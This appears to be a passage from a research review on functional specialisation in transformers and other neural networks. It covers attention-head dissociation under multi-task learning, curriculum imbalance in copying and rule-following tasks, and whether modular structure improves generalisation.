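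The score rose sharply over a limited range of training-set sizes, and the loss on held-out text also changed abruptly. Catteau and colleagues also tracked training on sets of 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences. The sudden improvement appeared only when the set was large enough, and networks trained on small sets soon overfit.

This is good evidence that the amount of data affects whether grammar heads form, but weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. Catteau and colleagues accept that a steep rise in a network with 32 heads does not prove there is a true threshold. The number of sequences at which the rise occurs also depends on the learning rate, because they stopped training before it converged. The score measures where one head attends, which does not show that the network needs that head.

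The BERT results also don't show the stages that the theory predicts for features of different strengths. The four most common grammatical relations all emerged at about the same training-set size, perhaps because they are about equally strong or because the network learns them together. The stages did appear in an artificial task where the next symbol depends on three groups of earlier positions of decreasing importance. Networks trained on larger datasets used more of the groups.

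### Similar tasks share heads

The hidden directions represent the distinct signals a network has to learn. Two tasks that need the same information contain fewer distinct signals, so their heads will probably separate less.

The experiments on BERT-base in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* fit this expectation. Three of the five tasks take two pieces of text as input and the other two take one. Pairs of tasks with different input formats had a mean dissociation score of 12.7%, compared with 3.0% for pairs with the same format.

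Format alone could explain this difference, since comparing two texts may require different heads from reading one. To separate format from other explanations, the researchers used AG-Pair, a two-article version of the AG topic task. They paired both versions with QNLI, which takes two texts, and with SST-2, which involves classifying a single text as positive or negative.

| Tasks | Input formats | Mean dissociation score |
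|---|---|---|
| AG and QNLI | Different | 10.1% |
| AG-Pair and QNLI | Same | 10.6% |
| AG and SST-2 | Same | 3.5% |
| AG-Pair and SST-2 | Different | 4.1% |

Changing AG to AG-Pair barely affected its scores with QNLI and SST-2. If format were the cause, the score with QNLI should have fallen sharply and the score with SST-2 should have risen sharply. The researchers conclude that task similarity matters more than format, and more similar tasks had lower scores under each of their four measures of similarity. But all four measures are calculated from language models, and the results might differ with other models.

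Format affects how much a task depends on its heads. In the networks trained with SST-2, removing the top 30% of heads for the topic task lowered accuracy by 5 points on AG and by 27 points on AG-Pair.

Factors other than similarity also influence specialisation. RoBERTa-base, which has as many heads as BERT-base but was pretrained differently, averaged 13.4% over the same ten pairs of tasks, compared with about 8.8% for BERT-base. Béna and Goodman found that sparse connections can encourage specialisation. The order and mix of tasks in training can also encourage it.

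### Roles that do not last

In the single-location model, heads may change sides but eventually settle. Language models can be less stable. In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on text resembling simple children's stories and tested it throughout training. The model retained most of the word associations it learned in all five seeds. But on three of the eight tests of sentence structure, accuracy peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed in every seed.

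| Test | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| End of sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Modal continuation | 87% | 66% |
| Adjective order | 89% | 64% |

Li and Sreedhar trained two more seeds to find the cause of the first collapse, and patched activations between the peak and final versions of the same network. Patching the residual stream in the first three layers raised accuracy by 38.3 points in one seed and 23.3 in the other, though the second result narrowly missed conventional statistical significance. Ablating single heads then identified one critical head in each seed, which was in the first layer both times but was not the same head.

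A head could lose its role because it got worse at everything or because training gave it another role. To distinguish these cases, Li and Sreedhar removed heads from the final networks and compared the effects on different tests. Removing some heads improved one test and harmed another, so these heads were still useful, and their new role probably interfered with the old one. Another head had only weakened, and removing it brought no improvement. Li and Sreedhar present this as a hypothesis from one small model, which is appropriate because their head-level analysis covers only three cases in two seeds.

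In-context learning can also disappear during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* used artificial data on which a network could succeed either by using examples in its input or by storing the answers in its weights. In-context learning emerged first and then gave way to stored answers, while the training loss kept falling. But Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that the final strategy was a hybrid of the two.

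An ability, or the head that supports it, can therefore be lost even while training loss falls. A map of specialised heads describes one checkpoint, and further training, including fine-tuning, may change the heads' roles.

### Forcing modules to compete

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) describes a training method that encourages specialisation. The method divides a layer of an image classifier into groups of neurons, or modules, that compete for each image. It keeps the module with the strongest total activation on and sets the others to zero. Only that module learns from the image's classification error, which tends to make it better at similar images.

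Without a further rule, one module could win every time and leave the rest unused. Rossigneux and Haroun therefore add two terms to the loss:

extra loss = average of H(q(x)) − H(q̄)

q(x) gives each module's share of the activation for image x, converted to probabilities with a softmax, and q̄ is the average of q(x) over a batch of images. H is entropy, which is zero when one module has all the probability and highest when all modules have equal shares. The first term favours giving one module most of the probability for each image, and the second favours equal use of the modules across images. Neither term uses the images' labels.

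A network with four modules in the second of its three hidden layers classified photographs into 100 classes with 57.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The winning module carried much more information about the class, 0.649 out of a maximum of 1.39, compared with 0.036 when the ordinary network's layer was divided in the same way. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

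The ablation results are more modest. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that won most often for it, removed the modules one at a time, and compared the drop in accuracy on the removed module's classes with the drop on all other classes.

| Network | Layer | Fall on own classes | Fall on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing modules | Second | 22.4 points | 11.4 points | 11.0 |
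| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 points | 21.6 points | 10.6 |
| Competing modules | Third | 27.3 points | 9.2 points | 18.2 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 points | 13.1 points | 6.8 |

In the second layer, competition barely changed the difference, even though information rose sharply, but it cut the damage to other classes by about half. In the third layer, specialisation clearly increased. The method also worked in a small image transformer, but the modules there were groups of neurons, so it remains open whether competition would separate attention heads in the same way.

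## Does the mix of tasks during training decide whether a network separates them?

Rossigneux and Haroun redesigned part of a network to make its modules specialise. Bruijns and colleagues kept the design of their copying networks fixed and changed only how often each task appeared during pretraining. Changing these frequencies affected how many networks generalised and how the successful ones worked internally.

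### Two tasks and two schedules

The task is the same as in the first section. Four solved examples show whether to copy the first symbol of the question (copy-first) or the last (copy-last).

| Task | Solved examples | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-first | tymzq:t, leohr:l, dwnub:d, pivfg:p | ckxas: | c |
| Copy-last | oebmq:q, ucpiv:v, nrdsa:a, ywhpz:z | gxlkt: | t |

The network again has two layers with four heads each. Bruijns and colleagues also tried a single layer, which could not solve the task.

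Throughout training in the balanced curriculum, each sequence has an even chance of following the copy-first or copy-last rule. The imbalanced curriculum uses 10% copy-first and 90% copy-last sequences for the first ten epochs (passes through the 20,000 training sequences). It then shifts steadily to 50:50 by epoch 90 and stays there for another 30 epochs.

Both curricula therefore end with the same mix of tasks, but copy-first makes up only a third of all sequences in the imbalanced run, compared with half in the balanced run. If networks trained on the imbalanced curriculum learn copy-first more reliably, extra training on it cannot be the reason.

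### How many networks generalised

Bruijns and colleagues counted a seed as generalising if the network got at least 90% of new sequences right on both tasks.

| Copy-first : copy-last | Training sequences | Seeds that generalised |
|---|---|---|
| 10:90 fading to 50:50 | Fixed set | 100 of 100 |
| 50:50 throughout | Fixed set | 22 of 100 |
| Copy-first dominant early, fading to 50:50 | Fixed set | 30 of 30 |
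| 15:85 throughout | Fixed set | 5 of 5 |
| 10:90 fading to 50:50 | Fresh every epoch | 19 of 20 |
| 50:50 throughout | Fresh every epoch | 0 of 20 |

It makes little difference which task dominates early, and the mix doesn't have to shift. Networks trained on a constant 15:85 mix still generalised, though more slowly. This is a useful control because a fading mix brings different sequences into the training set as the proportions change. The constant mix lacks that extra variety, which might otherwise have explained the generalisation. Five seeds are not many, but if the true success rate were 22%, all five would succeed only about once in 2,000 attempts.

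More surprisingly, balanced networks did worse with fresh data. New sequences in every epoch leave the network no fixed set to memorise, which should favour the general solution. The result is probably not bad luck, because with a true success rate of 22%, twenty failures in a row would happen less than 1% of the time.

Bruijns and colleagues suggest that partly memorised answers may help the network learn to use the context. This would fit Singh and colleagues' finding that strategies which compete during training can also help each other, but it remains a conjecture for the copying task. Memorisation cannot be the only thing that stops balanced networks from generalising, since they also fail when there is nothing to memorise.

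Networks trained on a balanced mix soon divide their probability about evenly between the first and last symbols, and the unsuccessful ones get stuck there. Networks that see mostly copy-last start by giving the last symbol most of the probability, even when the examples indicate the first, and then gradually learn the exceptions.

The size of the gap depends on the training settings. Bruijns and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), width and starting imbalance one at a time in two- and four-layer networks, with ten seeds per setting. Balanced networks generalised consistently at some settings, notably some learning rates, but imbalanced networks did so at many more. The advantage of imbalance is therefore fairly robust, although the 22% figure comes from a single combination of settings.

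### Removing the second layer's attention

Bruijns and colleagues mean-ablated the whole second-layer attention block in only the seeds that had generalised, to see how those networks worked.

| Curriculum | Copy-first accuracy after removal | Copy-last accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced, copy-last early | 2.06% | 99.1% |
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |

In the imbalanced networks, the block is specialised for copy-first by the definition used earlier, because removing it ruins that task but not the other. In the balanced networks, removing it harms both tasks. Bruijns and colleagues conclude that the two tasks develop separate pathways under imbalanced training and a shared one under balanced training.

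However, this is a single dissociation, and a simpler arrangement could produce it. The imbalanced network might copy the last symbol by default, with the second layer's attention overriding this when the labels indicate the first symbol. Without the override, the network would always give the last symbol. It would then get copy-first questions right only when the first and last symbols matched, which has a probability of 1 in 50, or 2%, close to the measured accuracy of 2.06%.

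The balanced result also suggests that the damaged network has lost information about the rule. If it gives the same mixture of answers under both rules, it picks the first symbol about 52% of the time and the last about 43%. It can still find the two candidates but can't use the rule to choose between them.

An invented example shows how similar the two kinds of network might be. Each number is how much that part of the network favours the first symbol over the last, so a negative number means it favours the last.

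| | Imbalanced | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the network | −3 | 0 |
| Second-layer attention, copy-first | +6 | +3 |
| Second-layer attention, copy-last | 0 | −3 |
| Total, copy-first | +3 | +3 |
| Total, copy-last | −3 | −3 |

The intact networks behave identically. In both, attention supplies the entire difference of 6 between the rules. Replacing attention's output with an average removes this contribution, because the first symbol varies between questions and the average favours no particular symbol. The imbalanced network is then left with −3 and always copies the last symbol, while the balanced network is left with a tie.

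On this account, the curriculum determines what the network does when it has no information about the rule. This is a real difference in organisation and could matter for later training, but it is a weaker claim than saying each rule has its own circuit. Showing separate circuits would also require finding components whose removal harms copy-last but leaves copy-first mostly intact.

The ablation also cannot show whether one head overrides the default alone or several do so together, because it removes all four heads in the layer at once.

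### Restoring one input at a time

Bruijns and colleagues then patched activations using corrupted inputs like the one described earlier, in which only the labels change to follow the other rule. They used accuracy instead of output scores to calculate recovery.

| Restored in the second layer | Imbalanced, copy-first | Imbalanced, copy-last | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
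| Queries | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Keys | 81.2% | 39.0% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Values | 19.7% | 19.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Keys and values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input to the feed-forward block | 54.9% | 89.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

In the balanced networks, keys determine where a head reads, and restoring them is enough to restore the answer under either rule. Perhaps the first layer uses the labels to mark the relevant symbol in the question, and the second layer's heads read the marked symbol. The same mechanism would then serve both tasks, and only the marked symbol would change.

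In the imbalanced networks, restoring the keys helps copy-first more, and restoring the input to the feed-forward block helps copy-last more. Bruijns and colleagues take this as evidence of two main routes, with copy-first depending on the keys and copy-last on the feed-forward block's input from the residual stream.

This resembles a double dissociation, but the two routes overlap. The feed-forward block comes after the attention block in the same layer, so its restored input includes the attention block's restored output. A high recovery shows that the feed-forward block can push the answer back to the last symbol even with the corrupted attention output still in the stream. It does not show that the feed-forward block got information about the rule without attention.

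The rest of the table suggests that it did not. With clean keys and values, the network is as accurate as on the original input, even though the first layer's output at the final colon still comes from the corrupted run. Any label information that had reached the final colon by then therefore made no measurable difference to accuracy. The ablation supports the same conclusion, since imbalanced networks without second-layer attention copy the last symbol whatever the labels are.

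The meaning of the full recovery on copy-last is also somewhat uncertain. Bruijns and colleagues note that the second layer's attention is sufficient but unnecessary for copy-last, and infer that the block can perform the task but normally doesn't need to. In the invented example, the corrupted labels would make attention add 6 to the first symbol and produce the wrong answer. Restoring the keys and values would remove that 6, and the default would apply again. Recovery would be complete even though attention contributed nothing to copying the last symbol.

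The averages for imbalanced networks also combine very different results from different seeds. The standard deviation is 34 percentage points for recovery on copy-last after restoring the keys, and 37 for recovery on copy-first after restoring the feed-forward input. For the balanced networks, no standard deviation in the table exceeds 0.6 points. Balanced training led the successful networks to nearly the same solution each time, whereas imbalanced training seems to have produced several.

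### Whether the rule leaves a readable trace

Bruijns and colleagues trained linear probes to predict which rule applied from the residual stream at the final colon, using 500 new sequences of each kind. The probes predicted the rule well only in the later layers of imbalanced networks. They never did well in balanced networks, although these networks gave the right answer about 99% of the time.

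Entanglement could explain this, but so could the single mechanism suggested by the patching results. If the second layer fetches the correct symbol, the final vector needs to represent only that symbol. The letter c could be the answer under either rule, depending on the question, so a vector that represents c does not show which rule led to it. The rule would have determined where the network read from, but would not be separately represented at the colon.

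A second measurement was the cosine similarity between the vectors at the final colon for pairs of inputs that differed only in the rule. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. After pretraining, and before any training to refuse, it was close to 1 in balanced networks and close to 0 in imbalanced ones.

The idea that a network might represent conflicting tasks along orthogonal directions has a history in neuroscience. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) described this as one solution to tasks in which the context determines which feature of the input matters. A change along one task's direction then leaves the other task's representation approximately unchanged.

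A high cosine similarity is harder to interpret, because a large component common to both vectors can hide a small but decisive difference. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, yet the sign of the second number separates them perfectly. A linear probe would easily detect such a difference if it were the same for all questions. The high similarity and the weak probe results together therefore suggest that balanced networks have no strong, consistent direction for the rule at this position.

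Equal shares of two tasks do not always have this effect. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, trained small transformers on sequences of numbers that follow a hidden rule,

q_t = a₁q_{t−1} + a₂q_{t−2} (mod 127)

where "mod 127" means taking the remainder after division by 127. After 3 and 5, the rule (1, 1) gives 5 + 3 = 8, while the rule (2, 3) gives 2 × 5 + 3 × 3 = 19. As in the copying task, the network has to infer the rule from the sequence. Chen and colleagues trained on equal shares of the two rules throughout, then probed for the rule.

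In all four two-layer networks, a probe on the hidden units of the second feed-forward block identified the rule with 98% to 99% accuracy. Probes on the first layer scored about 49%, no better than guessing, so the power of the probe alone does not explain the high scores. Probes on the second layer's attention gave less consistent results, with accuracies from 50% to 98%.

Chen and colleagues probed the hidden units inside the feed-forward block, while Bruijns and colleagues probed the residual stream, and the tasks also differed, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But they show that a network trained on a balanced mix can still have a clear internal record of the rule. Chen and colleagues did not remove parts of their networks to test whether the two rules depended on different parts, so the networks may still have used a shared mechanism.

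Probes could not read the rule from Chen and colleagues' one-layer networks, yet the one-layer network they tested on sequences with a random beginning continued sequences under both rules with at least 99.5% accuracy. A network can evidently apply two different rules without any linear trace of the rule at the places a probe examines.

### A benefit of imbalance without separate parts

The 22 balanced networks that generalised show that a network can generalise without separating the tasks. In the patching experiments, the successful balanced networks scored 99.6% on copy-first and 99.2% on copy-last before any intervention, and the successful imbalanced networks scored 99.6% and 98.4%. Among networks that had found the general solution, sharing a mechanism did not lower scores on these tests.

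Separation might still make the solution easier to find. But the curriculum could also improve generalisation in some other way and produce the separation as a by-product. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) gives an example in which imbalance improves generalisation without dividing the heads between the two kinds of data.

Chou and Hoang trained networks to classify the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 as odd or even. A shortcut is to check only whether the largest number is odd or even. For 4, 9, 2, 6 and 10, the sum is 31, which is odd, but the largest number is even, so the shortcut fails. Chou and Hoang varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training. They then tested the networks on 2,048 examples where the shortcut was always wrong, and counted a network as generalising if at some point it got them all right.

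| Shortcut correct in training | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 seeds | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The two-layer networks resemble the copying networks in that both do worst with an even mix and best with a strongly uneven one. In a related task with three possible answers, an uninformative shortcut is right a third of the time. No network with two layers and two heads generalised when the shortcut was right that often, but 93% did when it was right 15% of the time and 90% did when it was right half the time. Moving the shortcut's accuracy away from chance in either direction helped, much as either copying task can dominate early.

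This task has one correct rule for all examples, unlike the copying task. When the two-layer networks first generalised, at least 96% of their heads contributed to accuracy both where the shortcut worked and where it failed. Imbalance had helped without causing the networks to use separate heads for the two kinds of example.

Chou and Hoang propose that the network quickly masters the shortcut, after which the examples that fit it produce almost no error and stop driving learning. The rare exceptions still produce large errors, so they push the network to find the true rule. In a balanced mix, the shortcut is no better than guessing, and the network never masters it.

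The imbalanced copying networks fit this idea early in training, since they also learn a default before the exceptions. But the size of the errors cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose a network always gives the more common answer a probability of 0.9, matching a 90:10 mix. Each common example then produces a gradient of size 0.1 on the answer scores, and each rare example produces one of size 0.9 in the opposite direction. Because there are nine times as many common examples, the total gradients cancel.

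The same calculation can be done for learning to tell the two copying rules apart. Suppose the network already has an internal signal that is +1 under one rule and −1 under the other, but does not use it yet. If a fraction r of the sequences follow the more common rule, the pull towards using the signal is

r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r = 2r(1 − r)

which is 0.50 for a 50:50 mix and only 0.18 for 90:10. If the signal already existed, a balanced mix should teach the network to use it faster. The advantage of imbalance probably lies in helping the network build such a signal in the first place.

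Chou and Hoang's networks also show that strong pressure from the exceptions is not enough for generalisation. In the one-layer, one-head networks trained at 90%, the exceptions produced gradients almost nine times as large as those from other examples, but none of these networks generalised. Chou and Hoang did not intervene on the gradients, and they describe their evidence as correlational. Generalisation also did not always last. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached the threshold at 90%, but 15 of those later lost the ability to generalise.

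### Learning a common mechanism sooner

Imbalance may also help a network build its attention circuits sooner. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer on biographies of invented people, each with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. The network first learned how common each attribute was. Its performance then stalled for a long time before it began to learn facts about individuals.

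During this plateau, the network was developing the attention patterns it needed to look up a person by name. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a new network from scratch using the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the new network had no plateau. Making some people appear more often than others in training shortened the plateau, although too much imbalance led to overfitting. Changing the distribution during training worked better than any fixed imbalance they tried, because the network could build its circuits quickly and then learn about everyone.

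In this explanation, imbalance helps because the network builds circuits from the people it sees most often and then reuses them for everyone else. If the copying networks benefit in the same way, early practice on copy-last might build circuits that copy-first later reuses. The later separation would then not be what made learning easier. Nobody has tested this in the copying networks, but one way would be to transplant attention patterns between networks trained on the two curricula.

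Chen and colleagues also found that learning rules in sequence helped. Networks trained on all the rules together learned at most four, even with six layers. When they started with two rules and added another each time accuracy reached 95%, two-layer networks learned five and four-layer networks learned ten. All the earlier rules stayed in the training data. In a harder version with two rules and some numbers hidden, adding the second rule initially reduced accuracy on the first, but it recovered with further training.

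An uneven mix can also do harm. In the same study, one rule generalised when the network trained on 30% of that rule's possible examples and nothing else, but adding 5% of the other rule's examples prevented this. The resulting mix, about 14:86, is close to the ratio at which all the copying networks succeeded. In another comparison, a rule that failed with 30% of its examples succeeded when the network also trained on 50% of the other rule's. These comparisons come from a single seed, but they make it unlikely that one ratio is best for every pair of tasks.

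### Other causes of separation

The mix of tasks is only one of several influences on how a network arranges them. The review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* describes networks that learned to judge pictures of trees by their leaves in one garden and by their branches in another. Depending on the scale of their initial weights, the networks either kept all the information about both features in both gardens or compressed whichever feature was irrelevant in the current one. Bruijns and colleagues did not vary this scale in their sweep, so the effect of the curriculum might be weaker or stronger at a different scale.

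How long the network stays on one task can also matter. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units (2024)* studied simple networks that learn their weights together with a set of gates, which control how much each group of weights contributes. The weights divided into modules for different tasks only if each task lasted long enough before the next began. The gates also needed suitable constraints and a different learning rate from the weights. Otherwise the networks kept forgetting and relearning. Copying networks did not need long stretches on one task, since a constant 15:85 mix was enough for them to generalise.

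Balanced training can still produce specialised blocks, which Bruijns and colleagues occasionally found at particular settings in their sweep. The curriculum therefore affects how likely separation is but does not fully determine it. Comparing specialised and unspecialised balanced networks at the same settings would help show what separation does, because the curriculum would be held constant.

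## Do networks with specialised heads or layers generalise better?

The copying experiments cannot separate the effect of specialisation from that of the curriculum. A more direct test keeps the model and the data the same and changes only which heads can be trained on each task.

### Training only the most important heads

*Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* reports an experiment of this kind, in which researchers fine-tuned language models jointly on eight tasks from GLUE, a widely used set of language-understanding tests. For the last 5% to 15% of training, they ranked the heads by importance for each task and let each task's examples change only the top 10% to 30% of heads for that task. Everything outside the attention blocks trained as before.

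The method raised the average dissociation score in all five models, as intended. It also raised the average GLUE score by 0.76 points, with similar gains in every model. Each model then did slightly better on average than separate models fine-tuned on one task each.

Two controls on BERT-base help explain the gain. For the last column below, the researchers fine-tuned each model further on just four film reviews from the IMDB collection, then tested whether it could classify reviews as positive or negative.

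| Heads that each task trains late on | GLUE average (development set) | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.64 | 72.2% |
| A random 30% | 82.71 | 77.8% |
| Its most important 30% | 83.41 | 80.5% |

Assigning heads to tasks at random gave 5.6 of the 8.3 points gained on film reviews. The researchers suggest that giving tasks different heads reduces interference between them, so much of this gain may come from tasks sharing fewer heads, regardless of which heads each task gets.

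Less sharing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Two random selections of 30% of the heads overlap by 30% on average, while in the researchers' earlier five-task model the top heads for two tasks overlapped by 58% to 84%. If the GLUE tasks overlap similarly, they shared more heads when they trained their important ones than when they trained random ones, and the results were still better. Perhaps it helps a task to train heads it already uses. Restricting late training to a few heads might also help by limiting how much the model can overfit. A control in which every task trained the same random 30% would show whether dividing the heads matters at all, but the study doesn't include one.

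The film reviews are also a mild test of generalisation, because one of the eight GLUE tasks already involves judging whether a text is positive or negative. The advantage shrank quickly with more examples. With 32 reviews, the model with important-head training scored 83.3% and the ordinary model scored 82.1%.

The timing of the selection seems to matter too. An earlier method fixed each task's heads at the start of training on the eight tasks. With BERT-base, it averaged 80.1 on the GLUE test set, compared with 79.8 for ordinary training and 80.6 for late selection. The researchers suspect that a pretrained model's heads are not yet specialised enough to rank reliably.

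### Specialised layers in a hierarchical grammar

Evidence about layers is weaker. Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, trained transformers with up to six layers on sequences from an artificial grammar, which replaces a starting symbol with several others, then replaces each of those, and so on. For example, if each symbol is replaced by two, three rounds produce eight tokens. The tree of replacements determines which tokens are closely related.

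Liu compared causal models, which can only look back, with masked models, which see both sides of a hidden token and fill it in. The tests used

- sequences from training,
- new sequences of the same kind,
- new combinations of known rules, and
- sequences in which a different level of the grammar had unevenly distributed symbols.

Liu's specialisation score measures how much a layer's attention varies with the relationships between tokens in the tree. A layer that attends equally to close and distant relatives scores low. Liu defines the score only in words. The paper also describes three phases of training.

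| Training steps | Average specialisation score | Ability that emerges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5,000 | Rises from about 0.1 to 0.5–0.6 | Memorising training sequences |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | Fluctuates around 0.5–0.6 | Handling new sequences of the same kind |
| 15,000 to 35,000 | Causal: falls from about 0.6 to 0.5; masked: stays at 0.5–0.55 | Out-of-distribution generalisation |

Liu concludes that specialisation may be necessary for combining rules in new ways. The table gives little support for this, because nearly all of the rise happens while the models are memorising, and the causal model's average falls just as it begins to generalise out of distribution.

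Liu attributes the fall to the causal model concentrating its processing in its first layer. That layer scored 0.51 on the sequences with a different uneven level, far above the others. But on new combinations of known rules it scored only 0.24, while the second layer scored 0.49, so the explanation fits only one of the two out-of-distribution tests.

Liu also sometimes treats the scores as a measure of performance, describing the causal model's first layer and the masked model's last layer as performing comparably because both scored 0.51 on the hardest test. But two layers can have equally varied attention in models with very different accuracy. Liu did not remove or alter any layer, and accepts that only such interventions could show whether specialisation causes generalisation.

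Tests with new combinations can also be easier than they look. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply a series of simple functions to a string of letters. Two of these functions, sorting the letters and keeping only the vowels, give the same result in either order, so a network that has learned one order can get the other right without combining anything.

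Pruthi and colleagues found that networks trained only on final outputs reached 70% accuracy when every test series had at least a partial equivalent in training, but 4% when none did. Networks that also learned to write out the intermediate results did much better on new combinations. The study did not measure specialisation, but it matters for any claim that specialised layers help a network combine rules, because a test of that claim has to require behaviour that the network has not already learned.

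### Learning the rules before the violations

Bruijns and colleagues tested a different kind of generalisation, applying known rules to new sentences. They built an artificial language of short personal profiles. For example, Bob might live in Paris, speak French, keep a lizard and drink tea. Each profile contains five of nine features in any order, and each feature has four possible values and can be phrased in two ways.

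Five rules restrict which values can occur together:

| If the profile includes | It must also have | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Name: Alice | Job: builder | 10 |
| Sport: tennis | Location: Sydney | 5 |
| Pet: rat | Music: rock | 7 |
| Music: pop | Location: Chicago | 15 |
| Pet: crane | Job: doctor | 18 |

If two rules conflict, the one with the higher priority applies, so an Alice who owns a crane must be a doctor. A profile that doesn't mention the required feature breaks no rule, so an Alice with no stated job is acceptable.

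Bruijns and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on two curricula, with 20 seeds for each. In one curriculum, 40% of the sentences broke a rule throughout pretraining. In the other, this share rose from 5% to 80%, also averaging 40%. They then fine-tuned both groups on sentences that broke no rules.

After fine-tuning, both groups of networks almost never broke a rule in text they generated freely. Bruijns and colleagues also tested them on 250 prompts that did not appear in the training data. Each prompt triggers a single rule and stops just before the value that the rule determines. For example, a prompt gives the name Alice and ends with "works as a". On these prompts, the networks trained on the rising curriculum assigned clearly less probability to answers that broke the rule.

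Free text may have hidden the difference because a network can't break a rule if it never mentions the condition that triggers it. Half of the fine-tuning data triggered no rule. A targeted prompt states the condition and asks for the answer, so the rule always applies.

Other curricula show that the order of the data matters. When the share of rule-breaking sentences fell from 80% to 5%, the networks broke fewer rules at the end of pretraining than those trained on the rising curriculum. But after fine-tuning they broke more, about as many as networks that had seen 80% throughout. The rising curriculum did about as well as a constant 5%, even though it included eight times as much rule-breaking data.

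This differs from the copying experiments, where either task could dominate early and a constant uneven mix also worked. Here, learning the rules before seeing many violations seems to matter more than imbalance itself, because the reversed curriculum was also imbalanced but did not help.

Bruijns and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that applies the rules. They measured attention from the last word of a prompt to the word that triggers the rule, such as "Alice". In the first layer, this attention was stronger after the rising curriculum. When they removed this link in the first layer and rescaled the remaining attention to add up to one, violations became more likely in both groups, with a larger increase after the rising curriculum. Removing the link in later layers had less effect.

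They also patched the first layer's attention output from a prompt that triggers a rule into one that doesn't. This made the network more likely to give the answer the rule would have required, and the effect was again larger after the rising curriculum. They conclude that this curriculum concentrates the processing of conditions in the first layer, while the constant mix spreads it over several layers.

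Part of the difference could reflect how well the intact networks follow the rules. Suppose a network without access to the name chooses one of four jobs at random, and so breaks the rule 75% of the time. Removing the link raises that rate by 70 percentage points if the intact network breaks the rule 5% of the time, but by only 60 points if it does so 15% of the time. Patching has a similar problem, because a network that follows a rule more reliably should also respond more strongly to a patched condition. The attention weights avoid this problem, but they do not show that the network uses the information it attends to.

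None of these interventions made the output ungrammatical. This is weak evidence of specialisation for the rules, because any job would complete the sentence grammatically, and the network can produce one without having learned the name.

The advantage of the rising curriculum persisted with larger datasets and as many as 40 rules. Bruijns and colleagues also report it in a range of other settings, including networks with only one layer. If that is right, concentrating the work in the first of several layers cannot be the only cause.

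### Separate modules built in before training

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by fixing the separation in advance. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, did this in small feed-forward networks, which have no attention. The networks learned functions of two inputs with the form

f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)]

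Each input goes through its own function, ψ₁ or ψ₂, and a third function, χ, transforms the sum of their outputs. In the modular network, the two inputs pass through separate blocks before a later layer combines them. A fully connected network of the same size has no such restriction. A third network has the same shape as the modular one, but its first hidden layer mixes the inputs.

One of the target functions was a bell-shaped surface,

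f(x₁, x₂) = exp[−2(x₁² + x₂²)]

Qian and colleagues trained the networks only on points within a circle where both inputs had the same sign, then tested them where the signs differed. At the test point (0.5, −0.5), the correct value is e⁻¹, or 0.37. The modular network can learn from the training point (0.5, 0.5) that a first input of 0.5 contributes 0.25, and from (−0.5, −0.5) that a second input of −0.5 also contributes 0.25. Adding the contributions gives 0.5, which χ turns into 0.37.

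The modular network was typically about as accurate on the unseen combinations as on the familiar ones. Its two blocks had learned the squares of their inputs, up to a scale and a constant. The other two networks did much worse on unseen combinations. The same pattern appeared when Qian and colleagues built the target functions from random waves. This is much stronger evidence than Liu's, because the experimenters set the separation themselves and kept the training data the same.

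In two or three of 20 runs, however, the modular network learned a wrong function that fitted the training data as well as the correct one. In the simplest version of this function, each block squares its input but keeps the input's sign, and χ ignores the sign of the sum. The output is correct when both inputs have the same sign, but at (0.5, −0.5) the blocks' outputs cancel and the network gives 1 instead of 0.37. When Qian and colleagues varied the size of the training region, they excluded the five highest and five lowest of the 20 losses from each average, so the averages do not reflect these failures.

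They also tried to make an ordinary network develop modules during training. Their method adds a penalty of the form

penalty = Σ w² h²

where h is a neuron's activity and w is the weight of one of its outgoing connections. The penalty imitates the harm from noise that grows with a neuron's activity. It produced clearly separate groups of neurons on tasks where each output depended on a single input, whereas an ordinary penalty on large weights did not.

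But the network needed a lot of data. To find out that an output ignores an input, it has to see what happens when that input changes, and it has to do this throughout the space of possible inputs. With D independent inputs, the number of training points needed grows roughly as

N ≈ D × mᴰ

where m is the number needed for one input. If m is 10, two inputs require about 200 points and four require about 40,000. A learner that already knew which inputs belong together could manage with about m.

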